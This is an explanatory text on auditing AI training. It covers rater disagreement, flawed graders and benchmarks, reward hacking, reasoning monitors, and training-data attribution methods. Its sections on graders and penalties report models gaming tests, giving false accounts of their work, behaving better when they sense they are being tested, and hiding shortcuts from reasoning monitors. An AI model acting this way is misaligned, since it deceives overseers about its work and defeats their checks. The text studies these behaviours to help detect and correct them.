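Disagreement among raters becomes visible when the dataset records who cast each vote. Movva and colleagues found that the most divisive preference in Community Alignment was about format. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Neither preference is wrong, but an ordinary reward model gives each response one score for everyone, and training magnifies the majority's preference. If every rater always voted for their favourite format, a chatbot that began with an even mix would end up using lists more than 99.9% of the time at a β of 5. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, writing that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". Movva and colleagues suggest letting models adapt to each user on harmless matters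 such as format, but not on politics.

Arena's votes against refusals look like a preference that people hold. The visitors saw both answers and consistently chose the harmful one. Giving them more time would probably not change their minds, and hiring more raters of the same kind would only measure the preference more precisely. The researchers who reversed those labels were replacing the visitors' judgement with their own rather than correcting mistakes.

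Whether that was a repair depends on what the overseers want. Arena also uses its votes to rank chatbots. The votes against refusals belong in the ranking if it is meant to show which chatbots Arena's visitors like best, but they distort it if it is meant to show which are best for the public. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ranking with the labels reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

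OpenAI could call GPT-4o's flattery a fault because its Model Spec already discouraged flattery. Developers are often less explicit about length and format. If a company has never said how long its chatbot's answers should be, its data can show that raters favour long answers, but not whether the company should do anything about that preference.

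## Checking the grader when a model games a test or disagrees with its answer key

Graders such as tests and answer keys don't depend on raters' tastes, but the people who write them can make mistakes. In the earlier notation, a grader's score is the recorded target *Y*, and the work's real quality is *Y*∗. An investigator should suspect a gap between them when a model gets a high score for work that people judge to be bad, or a low score for work that is correct.

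### High scores for bad work

*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, means earning a high score in a way the overseers did not intend. For example, a coding model might get a program through its tests without fixing the fault the tests were supposed to catch. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) defines reward hacking as misbehaviour caused by flaws in the learning objective, which makes it a specification error almost by definition.

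The problem is older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated organisms, typically by keeping the ones that score best and varying them at random. Evolution often subverted the researchers' intentions, and sometimes it exposed unnoticed bugs in their code. These are anecdotes, so they don't show how often this happens. But the cause is unusually clear, because an evolved program has no notion of what its designer wanted, so the fault lay entirely in the simulator or the scoring rule.

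Language models learn to exploit gaps too. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training scenarios in which researchers planted loopholes. In one, harmful and harmless requests were written in different styles, and the models learned to behave safely when a situation resembled a test and unsafely otherwise. As the models became more capable, they exploited the loopholes more often, even while getting better at the real task.

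A rising score can therefore mix real improvement with gaming, and the average does not show how much of the rise comes from each. A grader can also work well for years and then fail. If weak models never exploited a loophole, that is little evidence that none exists, so overseers need to check the grader again when they start using it on a stronger model.

### Low scores for correct work

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked physicists for 50 unpublished research problems with answers that a computer could check. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. When the researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they at first marked several of its correct answers wrong. They went back to the experts, who found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched all the corrected ones. Its final score was 49 out of 50, and each uncorrected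 mistake would have lowered that score by two percentage points.

The remaining failure is weak evidence of a limit in the model. The problem asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution partly plays on the terms in the question. No other model solved it.

A little arithmetic shows why strong models are good at exposing faulty keys. Suppose a key is wrong on a share *k* of questions and a model is wrong on a share *m*. If their mistakes are independent and two wrong answers never match, the model is right in this share of the cases where it disagrees with the key:

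*k*(1 − *m*) / (*k* + *m* − *km*)

With a key that is wrong on 5% of questions, the results are:

| Model's true error rate | Share of disagreements in which the model is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 2% | 71% |

When models were weak, a grader could reasonably assume that nearly every disagreement with the answer key was the model's mistake. When a model is as reliable as the key, that assumption is wrong about half the time.

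The formula exaggerates if the expert and the model tend to get the same hard questions wrong, or if they make the same mistake and so don't disagree. The second is a concern in physics, where some of the experts used AI tools to help solve their problems. If a similar model helped write the key, a match with the key is weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

Sometimes the question is at fault. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two of their questions did not fully specify which mathematical conventions to use. They widened the key to accept the conventions that appeared in their runs. This was fair to the five models they tested, but a later model that used another legitimate convention could still be marked wrong.

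### Coding tests that fail in both directions

The SWE-Bench Pro benchmark tests whether models can make real changes to existing software. In eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks by examining the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each of these tasks repeatedly, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 (34.1%). Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions. Other tests checked too little and passed incomplete work. In some tasks,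 the instructions omitted requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

These faults arose because the benchmark's creators took its tasks from the history of real software projects, where the people involved could discuss what a change should do. The original programmers had often written a test only to check one particular solution.

The pass rate suggests that many faults were in the models' favour. If every broken task had rejected good work, no model could have passed more than about 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether because the tests were lenient, it guessed an unstated requirement or it had seen the original solution in training.

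Lenient tests are also harder to find. The engineers named weak coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agents named it in only 4.1%. Someone may complain when a test rejects good work, but an undeserved pass looks like success. The true share of broken tasks could be higher than either review found, because neither covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter.

Auditing the tasks that a model fails can uncover many flaws, but it is a poor way to find tests that are too easy to pass. SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark, contains 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports on a later audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Despite the expert review, the audit found flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is at least 16% of the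 benchmark.

### A procedure for checking a grader

1. **Sample surprising scores in both directions.** These include a strong model failing a task that weaker ones pass, several models giving the same "wrong" answer, and a sudden jump in one model's score. Add some ordinary scores at random.
2. **Have people judge the work blind.** They should not know its score or which model produced it, and should form their own view before they see the answer key.
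3. **Repair the grader.** Correct the key, rewrite the test or clarify the question, and record the reason for each change.
4. **Rescore every model**, including those whose results looked normal.

The random sample matters because people can use surprising scores to find faults but not to estimate how common they are. It also needs to be fairly large. If people check 50 randomly chosen passes and find nothing wrong, the true share of undeserved passes could still be nearly 6%.

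Blind judging helps keep reviewers from defending an answer key or a favourite model. OpenAI's engineers worked partly blind. They formed their own view before reading the automated analysis, but they could see the reference solution from the start. The physicists knew that a model had disagreed with their work when they rechecked it. This matters less for a calculation, which they could redo, than it would for an essay.

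Judges should also examine the work itself and ignore the model's description of it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a grader marked some attempts by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating. The model's account of what it had done was so plausible that the grader seemed to have a bug, but a closer look at the code showed that the account was false and the grader was right. A surprising score is a reason to check the grader, but the check may confirm the score.

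Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Ten have tests so strict that they reject everything, and another ten have tests that accept incomplete work.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work on the 80 sound tasks | 60 | 58 |
| Correct work on the 10 strict tasks (all rejected) | 9 | 5 |
| Correct work on the 10 lenient tasks | 6 | 2 |
| Passes on the 10 lenient tasks | 6 | 10 |
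| Original score | 66 | 68 |
| Score after repairing only the strict tests | 75 | 73 |
| Score after repairing both kinds | 75 | 65 |

Model B starts ahead although it does less correct work. If the overseers repair only the strict tests, perhaps because a developer complained about them, the ranking becomes correct but the models' scores are still almost equal. The ten-point difference appears only after the overseers also repair the tests that nobody had a reason to complain about. Correcting only one model's score would be even worse, since reviewing a model's failures can only raise its score.

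### A penalty that hid the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often shows that a model has noticed a shortcut and plans to take it. Investigators can use this text to find the gap in the grader. Baker and colleagues found that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs, even when the monitor is a weaker model.

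Developers can destroy this evidence by punishing a model for what it writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

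Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number it took silently rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Its use of the vocabulary fell much further, presumably because it also used fewer of those words when it mentioned a shortcut. Someone who monitored the run by counting those words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter.

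In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, since models often find more of them as training goes on.

The overseers of such a model are like the invented housing office whose tenants had stopped reporting faults. The shortcuts are still there, but the overseers no longer have a record of where to look for them. They also lose evidence about the model. If it writes that a shortcut goes against the purpose of a task and then takes it, a reader can rule out an innocent misunderstanding, but the same behaviour could be a mistake if the model writes nothing.

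Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warns that written reasoning is an incomplete record even without a penalty. An investigator can therefore treat an open mention of a shortcut as strong evidence, but should never treat the lack of a mention as proof that there was no shortcut.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning.) The same error affected two earlier models, and Anthropic had already found and reported a separate, much smaller error. One contributor to the post guesses that these accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their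 reasoning than OpenAI's do.

Redwood Research suggests two checks that take little effort. The first is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the grader receives. If 8% of episodes contain the error, the chance that none of the 100 contains it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But the smaller accident affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly have missed it. The second check is to change only the reasoning in an episode and see whether the score changes. A computer can run this check on many episodes, so it is more likely to find rare errors.

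Penalising shortcuts is safer than penalising a model for mentioning them, but it carries a milder version of the same risk. Overseers can penalise only the shortcuts they detect, so the penalty may lead a model to prefer those they don't. Overseers can reduce this risk by fixing the gap so that the shortcut is no longer rewarded, and by keeping some checks out of training.

### Who is at fault

A gap in a grader is a specification error, and there is a good case for not also blaming the model. Training pushes a model towards whatever scores highly, so a model that takes a high-scoring shortcut has done what its target supports and, by the definition used here, has made no model error. IBM's models, for example, learned to exploit loopholes that researchers had planted. The instructions may also be so vague that a model can't tell a shortcut from a legitimate solution. Some tasks in SWE-Bench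 Pro had hidden requirements that no one could reasonably have inferred, and a model that tries to work out what such a test requires is not obviously cheating.

The argument for blaming the model is that, unlike an evolved program, it can often recognise what a task is for. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on tasks designed to tempt models to cheat, and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Both faced the same gaps, so these alone cannot explain the difference. On one task where Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, adding a sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same sentence cut the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

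These results come from a couple of days' work that the author calls very tentative. The drop from 34% to 7% shows Fable 5.2 could complete the task without cheating, or at least refrain from cheating, when it had reason to think someone was measuring its conduct. This suggests it had some idea of what the testers would object to. The drop doesn't prove that the model intended to deceive anyone in the other attempts.

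*Why do models task game* finds that, across many models, those that cheat more on tasks are also more likely to invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use software that doesn't exist. This pattern also suggests a cause beyond individual graders, which may be a general disposition in the models or their developers' priorities. When these models misrepresent their work, their reasoning often contains no plan to deceive, and it is unclear how much of the misrepresentation is intentional.

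A model's disposition to cheat may well come from training too, which would make overseers responsible for it, but often not the same overseers who wrote the test. The people who wrote a benchmark are responsible for its gaps. If a model never trained on that benchmark, the gaps can't have taught it to exploit them, and the model's developer has to explain where the habit came from. When a model exploits the grader that trained it, the same organisation is usually responsible for both the grader and the habit.

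An investigator can test how much the model contributed to the cheating by stating the intended task explicitly, including which kinds of solution do not count, and running the model again without closing the loophole. If the cheating stops, unclear instructions were probably an important cause. If it continues, and the model can correctly explain in a separate conversation what the task's author wanted, misunderstanding is no longer a good explanation. The new instructions should not suggest that anyone is testing the model, since that alone might change its behaviour.

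The overseers should repair the grader in either case, but repairing it does not undo what a model has already learned from it. When a model learned to cheat on programming tests in the Anthropic experiment, it also began to misbehave in unrelated work. A developer that finds a flaw in the grader after training therefore has to test the model on other tasks too, and may have to retrain it from a version that never encountered that grader.

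## Tracing a behaviour back to the data that taught it

Repairing a model's training is easier if the developer knows which data caused the problem, but a chatbot may have learned from hundreds of thousands of examples. *Training-data attribution* methods narrow the search by estimating how the model's behaviour would change if the developer retrained it without a given example.

### Removing data and retraining

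*Leave-out retraining* is the most convincing way to test whether suspected examples taught a model a behaviour. Researchers train one model on all the data and another on everything except those examples, then compare their behaviour. They also train a third model with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, because shrinking a dataset can itself change a model. If removing the suspected examples changes the behaviour more than random removal does, those examples helped to cause it.

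Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used this test to study how small language models learn grammar. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used an attribution method to pick the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not directly show the phenomenon, and retrained without them. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. In the five cases where they could make the comparison, removing 60,000 direct examples reduced accuracy less than removing the indirect ones. The comparison was uneven, because they chose the direct examples at random rather than for their influence. Still, an investigator who looks only for examples that display a behaviour may miss some that teach it.

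Testing every example separately would take one training run per example, which is impractical for a large language model. The results would also be hard to interpret. If two examples teach the same thing, removing only one of them changes nothing. Chance also affects the results. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) note in *f-INE* that the same example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. Investigators therefore remove examples in groups and average over several runs, and they need a less compute-intensive method for choosing the groups.

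### Influence functions

Statisticians devised influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-Box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern machine learning. The influence of a training example *z* on a behaviour φ is the rate at which φ would change if *z* counted for slightly more in training:

*I*(*z*, φ) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

- θ is the list of the trained model's weights.
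- φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability of a particular answer. Its gradient, ∇φ, shows how fast φ changes as each weight changes.
- *L*(*z*, θ) is the loss on *z*, which measures how badly the model predicts that example. Training pushes the weights against its gradient, which explains the minus sign.
- *H*, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average loss over all the data. Multiplying by its inverse allows for the other examples, which resist changes to weights that they depend on.

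The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the average loss, where the slope is zero. Giving *z* a small extra weight ε adds a slope of ε∇*L*(*z*, θ). To bring the slope back to zero, the parameters θ must move by −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ), and multiplying this movement by ∇φ gives the change in behaviour. Removing one of *n* examples means setting ε to −1/*n*.

Suppose the invented housing office has a crude model that predicts the same number of reported faults for every block, equal to the average across all blocks. Nine blocks reported 4 faults and one reported 14, so the model predicts 5. With half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian is 1 and the unusual block's gradient is 5 − 14 = −9. Its influence on the prediction is 9, so the formula estimates that removing it from the ten blocks would change the prediction by −9/10 = −0.9. The true change is −1, because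 the other nine blocks average 4.

The approximation is less reliable for neural networks. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that developers rarely train them to a minimum, and that the loss often has flat or downward-curving directions where the formula fails. Standard fixes make the calculation possible but change what it estimates. Dai and colleagues therefore treat influence as the trained model's response to extra weight on an example, rather than a direct prediction of what retraining would do. Koh and Liang found that approximations can still be useful when the theory does not hold, for example to detect errors in a dataset.

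The other obstacle is the Hessian's size. For a model with 7 billion weights, it has 49 billion billion entries. Researchers usually replace it with an approximation, such as K-FAC or its refinement EK-FAC, that uses much smaller matrices for each layer.

### Comparing gradients

A simpler approach leaves out the curvature. One training step on *z* moves the weights by −η∇*L*(*z*, θ), where η is the step size, and so changes φ by about −η∇φ · ∇*L*(*z*, θ). TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up these changes over copies of the model saved at different times *t* during training:

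TracIn(*z*, φ) = −Σₜ ηₜ ∇φ(θₜ) · ∇*L*(*z*, θₜ)

TracIn does not require the model to be at a minimum of the loss, but it assumes that each training step is small and ignores how later steps alter the effect of earlier ones. TRAK, from 2023, treats the model as roughly linear near its trained weights. It compresses each gradient into a shorter list of numbers with a random projection, which approximately preserves comparisons between gradients. It then corrects for directions that many examples share, which serves the same purpose as the inverse Hessian.

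An example with a very large gradient can score highly for almost any behaviour. Some methods therefore compare only the directions of the gradients, using their cosine similarity.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested several of these methods on small language models. They trained each model with and without the sentences containing a particular construction or fact, and kept the cases where only the model trained on those sentences had learned it. Then they measured what share of each method's ten top-ranked sentences came from the removed set. The best score among these methods was 86% for phrases like "there are few cars", 35% for facts, and only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" in the largest model, though a keyword search found the reflexive pronouns every time. Plain gradient similarity did worst throughout.

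Some of the apparent misses may be real influences. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In one test on facts, two-thirds of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Removing the sentences that mentioned both, along with some that mentioned only the rarer one, lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% on the facts that the data supported.

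### Comparing activations

Probe-based methods use a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a text. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri describe one such method in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). They studied OLMo 2, a language model for which the Allen Institute for AI, its developer, published the training data and intermediate versions. After training on preference data, the model began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused, if they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

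For each of 150 such requests, Xiao and Aranguri subtracted the activations for the earlier version's refusal from those for the later version's answer. They averaged the differences to get a direction for the behaviour. Then, for each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference aligned with the behaviour's direction.

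Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs cut it by 78% but slightly reduced mathematics performance. The probe took about 12 GPU-hours. A gradient method took 128 and generally worked less well, though it did better when the researchers removed the fewest pairs.

Swapping the labels worked, which suggests that many of them were wrong. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had chosen the preferred responses using a written set of criteria, so the first thing to check is whether the criteria were flawed or GPT-4o misapplied them.

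Xiao and Aranguri also used four methods to rank the 20 language models that wrote the responses by how much they contributed to the behaviour, and each method gave a different top four. Dropping every pair that involved any model from one of these top fours cut the behaviour by 84%. But if all 20 models appeared equally often in the data, this would have removed 37% of it, far more than the 8% removed in the main test. To show that those four models were responsible, one would have to compare this result with the effect of dropping four others.

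*Concept Influence*, Kowal and colleagues' method, combines activations with influence functions. It keeps the influence formula but sets φ to **v** · *a*(*x*), where *a*(*x*) is the model's activations on a test text and **v** is a direction that represents a concept such as "evil". An investigator can then search for training examples that promote the concept, rather than ones that share words with one test answer.

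Kowal and colleagues show that faster probes are simplified versions of this formula. If one ignores curvature, and also ignores how a change of weights carries over from one text to another, the score becomes roughly:

**v** · [*a*(training answer) − *a*(model's own answer)]

An even faster method leaves out the model's own answer and computes only **v** · *a*(training answer), but the result no longer shows whether the example would teach the model anything new.

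In the team's tests on datasets that were half harmful, filtering with Concept Influence reduced the "evil" ratings most. The fastest probe sometimes failed completely on mistaken mathematics, presumably because a wrong sum does not look evil. It did best on a real dataset of conversations, where most of the harm was probably easier to recognise. A model trained on the 5% of conversations that the probe ranked safest followed instructions as well as a model trained on all of them, and its "evil" rating was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3.

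The times in the table come from Kowal and colleagues' test and don't include approximating the Hessian. At those rates, processing a million examples would take about 14 days with Concept Influence and 16 hours with the fastest probe.

| Method | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-out retraining | Several training runs for each group of examples | The runs differ only in the data removed and in chance |
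| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds per 1,000 examples | Training reached a minimum, and the change in the data is small |
| TracIn | A gradient for every example at every saved copy | Steps are small and their effects simply add up |
| TRAK | A compressed gradient for every example, ideally from several copies | The model is roughly linear near its trained weights |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples | As for influence functions, and the direction represents the concept |
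| Probes | 57 to 142 seconds per 1,000 examples | Examples that resemble the behaviour inside the model also teach it |

### Influential examples with nothing obvious in common

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to study emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated questions. They trained OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. After this training, about 45% of its answers to a varied set of questions were misaligned. They then compared different ways of choosing a fifth of the examples to remove, retraining the model 12 times for each.

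Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The scores therefore measured something real, but the remaining 40% rate shows that the harm did not come only from a few especially bad examples.

The team could not say what made an example influential. They had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the person asking. Influential examples tended to be more wrong and more overconfident, but selecting examples by these ratings changed the model less than selecting them by influence. An organisation could therefore use influence scores to filter its data and still not know what to tell the people who wrote the advice.

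The rankings also depended on the model. Rankings from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for careers and education. Because an example's influence depends partly on the model, it is a poor measure of how careless the writer was.

### A planted behaviour with a known cause

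Attribution is harder to check in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training examples and a grader scores them. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a test in which the right answer is known. Nautiyal first taught a small Qwen model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT", by repeatedly showing it ten examples. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement-learning steps, about half of the model's outputs were eligible for a large bonus, which they received if they contained "QZXBT". A successful attribution method should pick out the outputs that received the bonus.

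In leave-out retraining on a closely matched earlier version, removing these outputs reduced the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other outputs had no effect in any run.

The attribution methods found the outputs that had received the bonus much more often than chance, but so did a ranking that used no information about the behaviour. Nautiyal ranked the outputs with TracIn, cosine similarity and a simplified version of TRAK, and took as many from the top of each list as had received the bonus. Around 40% of those were correct, against about 9% by chance. Ranking by the size of the gradient alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance, and matched or beat the best attribution method in two of the three runs.

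| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding the outputs that received the bonus** | | | |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Best method that used the behaviour | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| **Telling single outputs apart (0.5 is chance)** | | | |
| Gradient direction | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Gradient size | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The training method explains this. For each prompt the model wrote four outputs, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. If all four earned the same reward, the group had no effect on the weights. The bonus made rewards differ, so it produced large gradients whatever behaviour it rewarded. The rankings identified the steps in which the model learned something, but not which outputs had taught it "QZXBT". Among the early steps that changed the model, every method performed about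 as well as chance. None could have done much better, because Nautiyal had recorded only one gradient per step, shared by all the outputs in that step.

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each output in a new set and checked whether the methods ranked outputs containing "QZXBT" above others written for the same prompt. By then the model used the word in 82 to 93% of outputs, so an output without it was unusual. A simple measure of the probability the model assigned to its own text identified the word at least as well as any gradient method.

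The lower half of the table shows the results corrected for this. Direction did better than chance in the second and third runs, and size in the first and third. When Nautiyal drew a new set of outputs from the second run's model, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which chance could explain. A researcher who had done only one run could have reported that direction works, that size works or that both do.

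BehaviorTrace covers one small model and one nonsense word, "QZXBT", which a text search would have found immediately. But it suggests a better approach, which is to use the gradient for the word alone instead of the whole response. In all three runs, that gradient pointed in the same general direction as a target built from real outputs that contained the word. The other words in a whole response had obscured this match. The target had to come from real outputs, because one that Nautiyal built by putting the word at the start of a reply did not match.

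### When the cause is spread across the data

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, applied Xiao and Aranguri's probe to OLMo 3, but this time it failed. They tested only one form of sycophancy, dropping a correct answer when the user objects. OLMo 3 did this in 12% of tests before preference training and 32% after. Removing the 60,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, out of about 260,000, did not reduce the sycophancy. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to produce the full effect, so the developer could have discarded over 70% of the data at random without weakening it.

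Reading the pairs would not have revealed the cause either. Only 4% contained more than one exchange, and the team found none in which the assistant gave in to an objection. The data also didn't reward agreement in general. When only one of the two responses endorsed a user's false claim, that response was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

The cause was the source of the responses. In almost half of the pairs, the developer had taken the preferred response from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small one, expecting the large model to write better answers. Nobody had compared the two responses. The large model also gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on those pairs produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, while training with the labels reversed produced one that gave in 0.6% of the time. Across 15 combinations of source models, the ratio between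 the source models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in.

This is evidence about one of the overseers' decisions, and no search for bad examples could have found it. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing source models with similar levels of sycophancy.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had similar trouble with seven habits that a version of OLMo 3 showed after training on 25,000 example conversations. They removed the 10% and then the 25% of examples that several attribution methods ranked highest. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples told users that their feelings were valid, or something similar, yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say so less often. The exception was refusing harmful requests, which filtering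 did reduce.

The methods themselves could work. Rosser and Lee also mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and removed half of the mixture in different ways.

| How they chose the half to remove | Share that was risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
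| Change in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model that read each example | 97.3% | 0% |

Rosser and Lee suspect that the seven habits mostly came from earlier training, and that almost any chatbot data would have brought them out. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of them. If they are right, the examples responsible were not in the dataset they searched. The evidence is tentative, partly because they used a small, cheap version of the training. A reader who tried to reproduce a reported rise in one habit from 29% to 96% commented on their post that the model already scored 69% beforehand, which would leave much less for filtering to remove.

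### Choosing between a search and a wider change

Searching for the responsible examples makes sense when the cause is concentrated, as with the financial advice. When the cause is spread across the dataset, an investigator will learn more by describing the dataset as a whole, including who or what produced each part and how the preferred responses differ on average from the rejected ones. The remedy is then to change the source of the responses, the labelling rule or the reward.

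Random removal can't show whether the cause is concentrated or diffuse. The risky advice was a concentrated cause, but removing half of the mixture at random still left most of the misalignment, because half of the bad examples remained. An investigator needs to compare targeted removal with random removal. If targeted removal doesn't reduce misalignment more, the cause may be diffuse, or the attribution method may have failed. To help separate these explanations, the investigator can plant a known cause in the same dataset and check whether the method finds it.

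An investigator can combine these checks as follows:

1. **Find the stage.** Measure the behaviour before and after each stage of training, and search the data from the stage in which it appeared.
2. **Try simple searches first.** Use keywords, a language model that reads the examples, gradient size and the probability of the text. An attribution method is worth its cost only if it does better than these.
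3. **Repeat the ranking** with new random seeds and, in reinforcement learning, new outputs. Drop examples that rank highly only once.
4. **Remove and retrain.** Compare the result with removing equally many random examples of similar length and type. Use test questions that played no part in the ranking.
5. **Correct and retrain.** If removal worked, put the examples back with corrected labels. If the behaviour stays away, the labels were probably at fault rather than the texts.
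6. **Test the source.** Before blaming a contractor, a group of raters or a model, remove everything it supplied and compare the result with removing the same amount of similar material from other sources.

Steps 4 to 6 need enough runs to distinguish a real drop in misalignment from ordinary variation between runs. Suppose the misalignment rate varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With one run of each kind, the difference between them has a standard error of 5.7 points, so a drop of 5 points is weak evidence. With 12 runs of each kind, the standard error is 1.6 points and the same drop is good evidence. Retraining was the largest expense in Rosser and Lee's study, so investigators will be tempted to skip it. Doing so risks a mistaken attribution, which Sindlinger and colleagues warn can lead to unwarranted blame.

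Step 6 can also mislead if a source had an unusual assignment. Suppose a contractor wrote all of a chatbot's medical examples, and removing them makes the chatbot less overconfident. The contractor may have written badly, or the developer may have told its writers never to express doubt. Retraining shows that the examples taught the habit, but finding out who chose it requires reading the instructions the contractor received.

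## Using the findings to oversee the organisation

An organisation that traces a model's behaviour to its source may learn that its staff judge some people unfairly, that a manager chose the wrong target or that a supplier followed bad instructions. It could rarely have learned this as clearly without the model. But it still has to act on the finding, and it may have reasons to regret investigating.

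### Why a model is easier to question than a manager

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager who rejects a woman may lie about the reason or not know it, and can't reliably say what would have happened if she had been a man. Statistics on past choices often don't show whether a firm discriminated either. If it has hired ten people for a job in five years and 20 qualifications might be relevant, no two applicants will be similar enough to compare. In one experiment, résumés with typically white names got 50% more calls from employers than otherwise identical ones with typically Black names. That is strong evidence of discrimination in general, but it doesn't prove that any particular applicant was discriminated against.

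The argument depends on separating two programs that people usually treat as one. The *trainer* uses past cases to produce a scoring rule, and the *screener* applies that rule to new people. Whoever sets up the trainer must choose the outcome to predict, the inputs to use and the training procedure, including which past cases it learns from. The screener follows mechanically from these choices. A gap between groups must therefore come from one of these choices or from a difference that already existed among the applicants.

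An examiner can inspect each choice and experiment with it:

- **Compare the outcome with the firm's other records.** A firm might say that it predicts punctuality because it values punctuality most. If years of its performance reviews never mention punctuality, that explanation is hard to believe.
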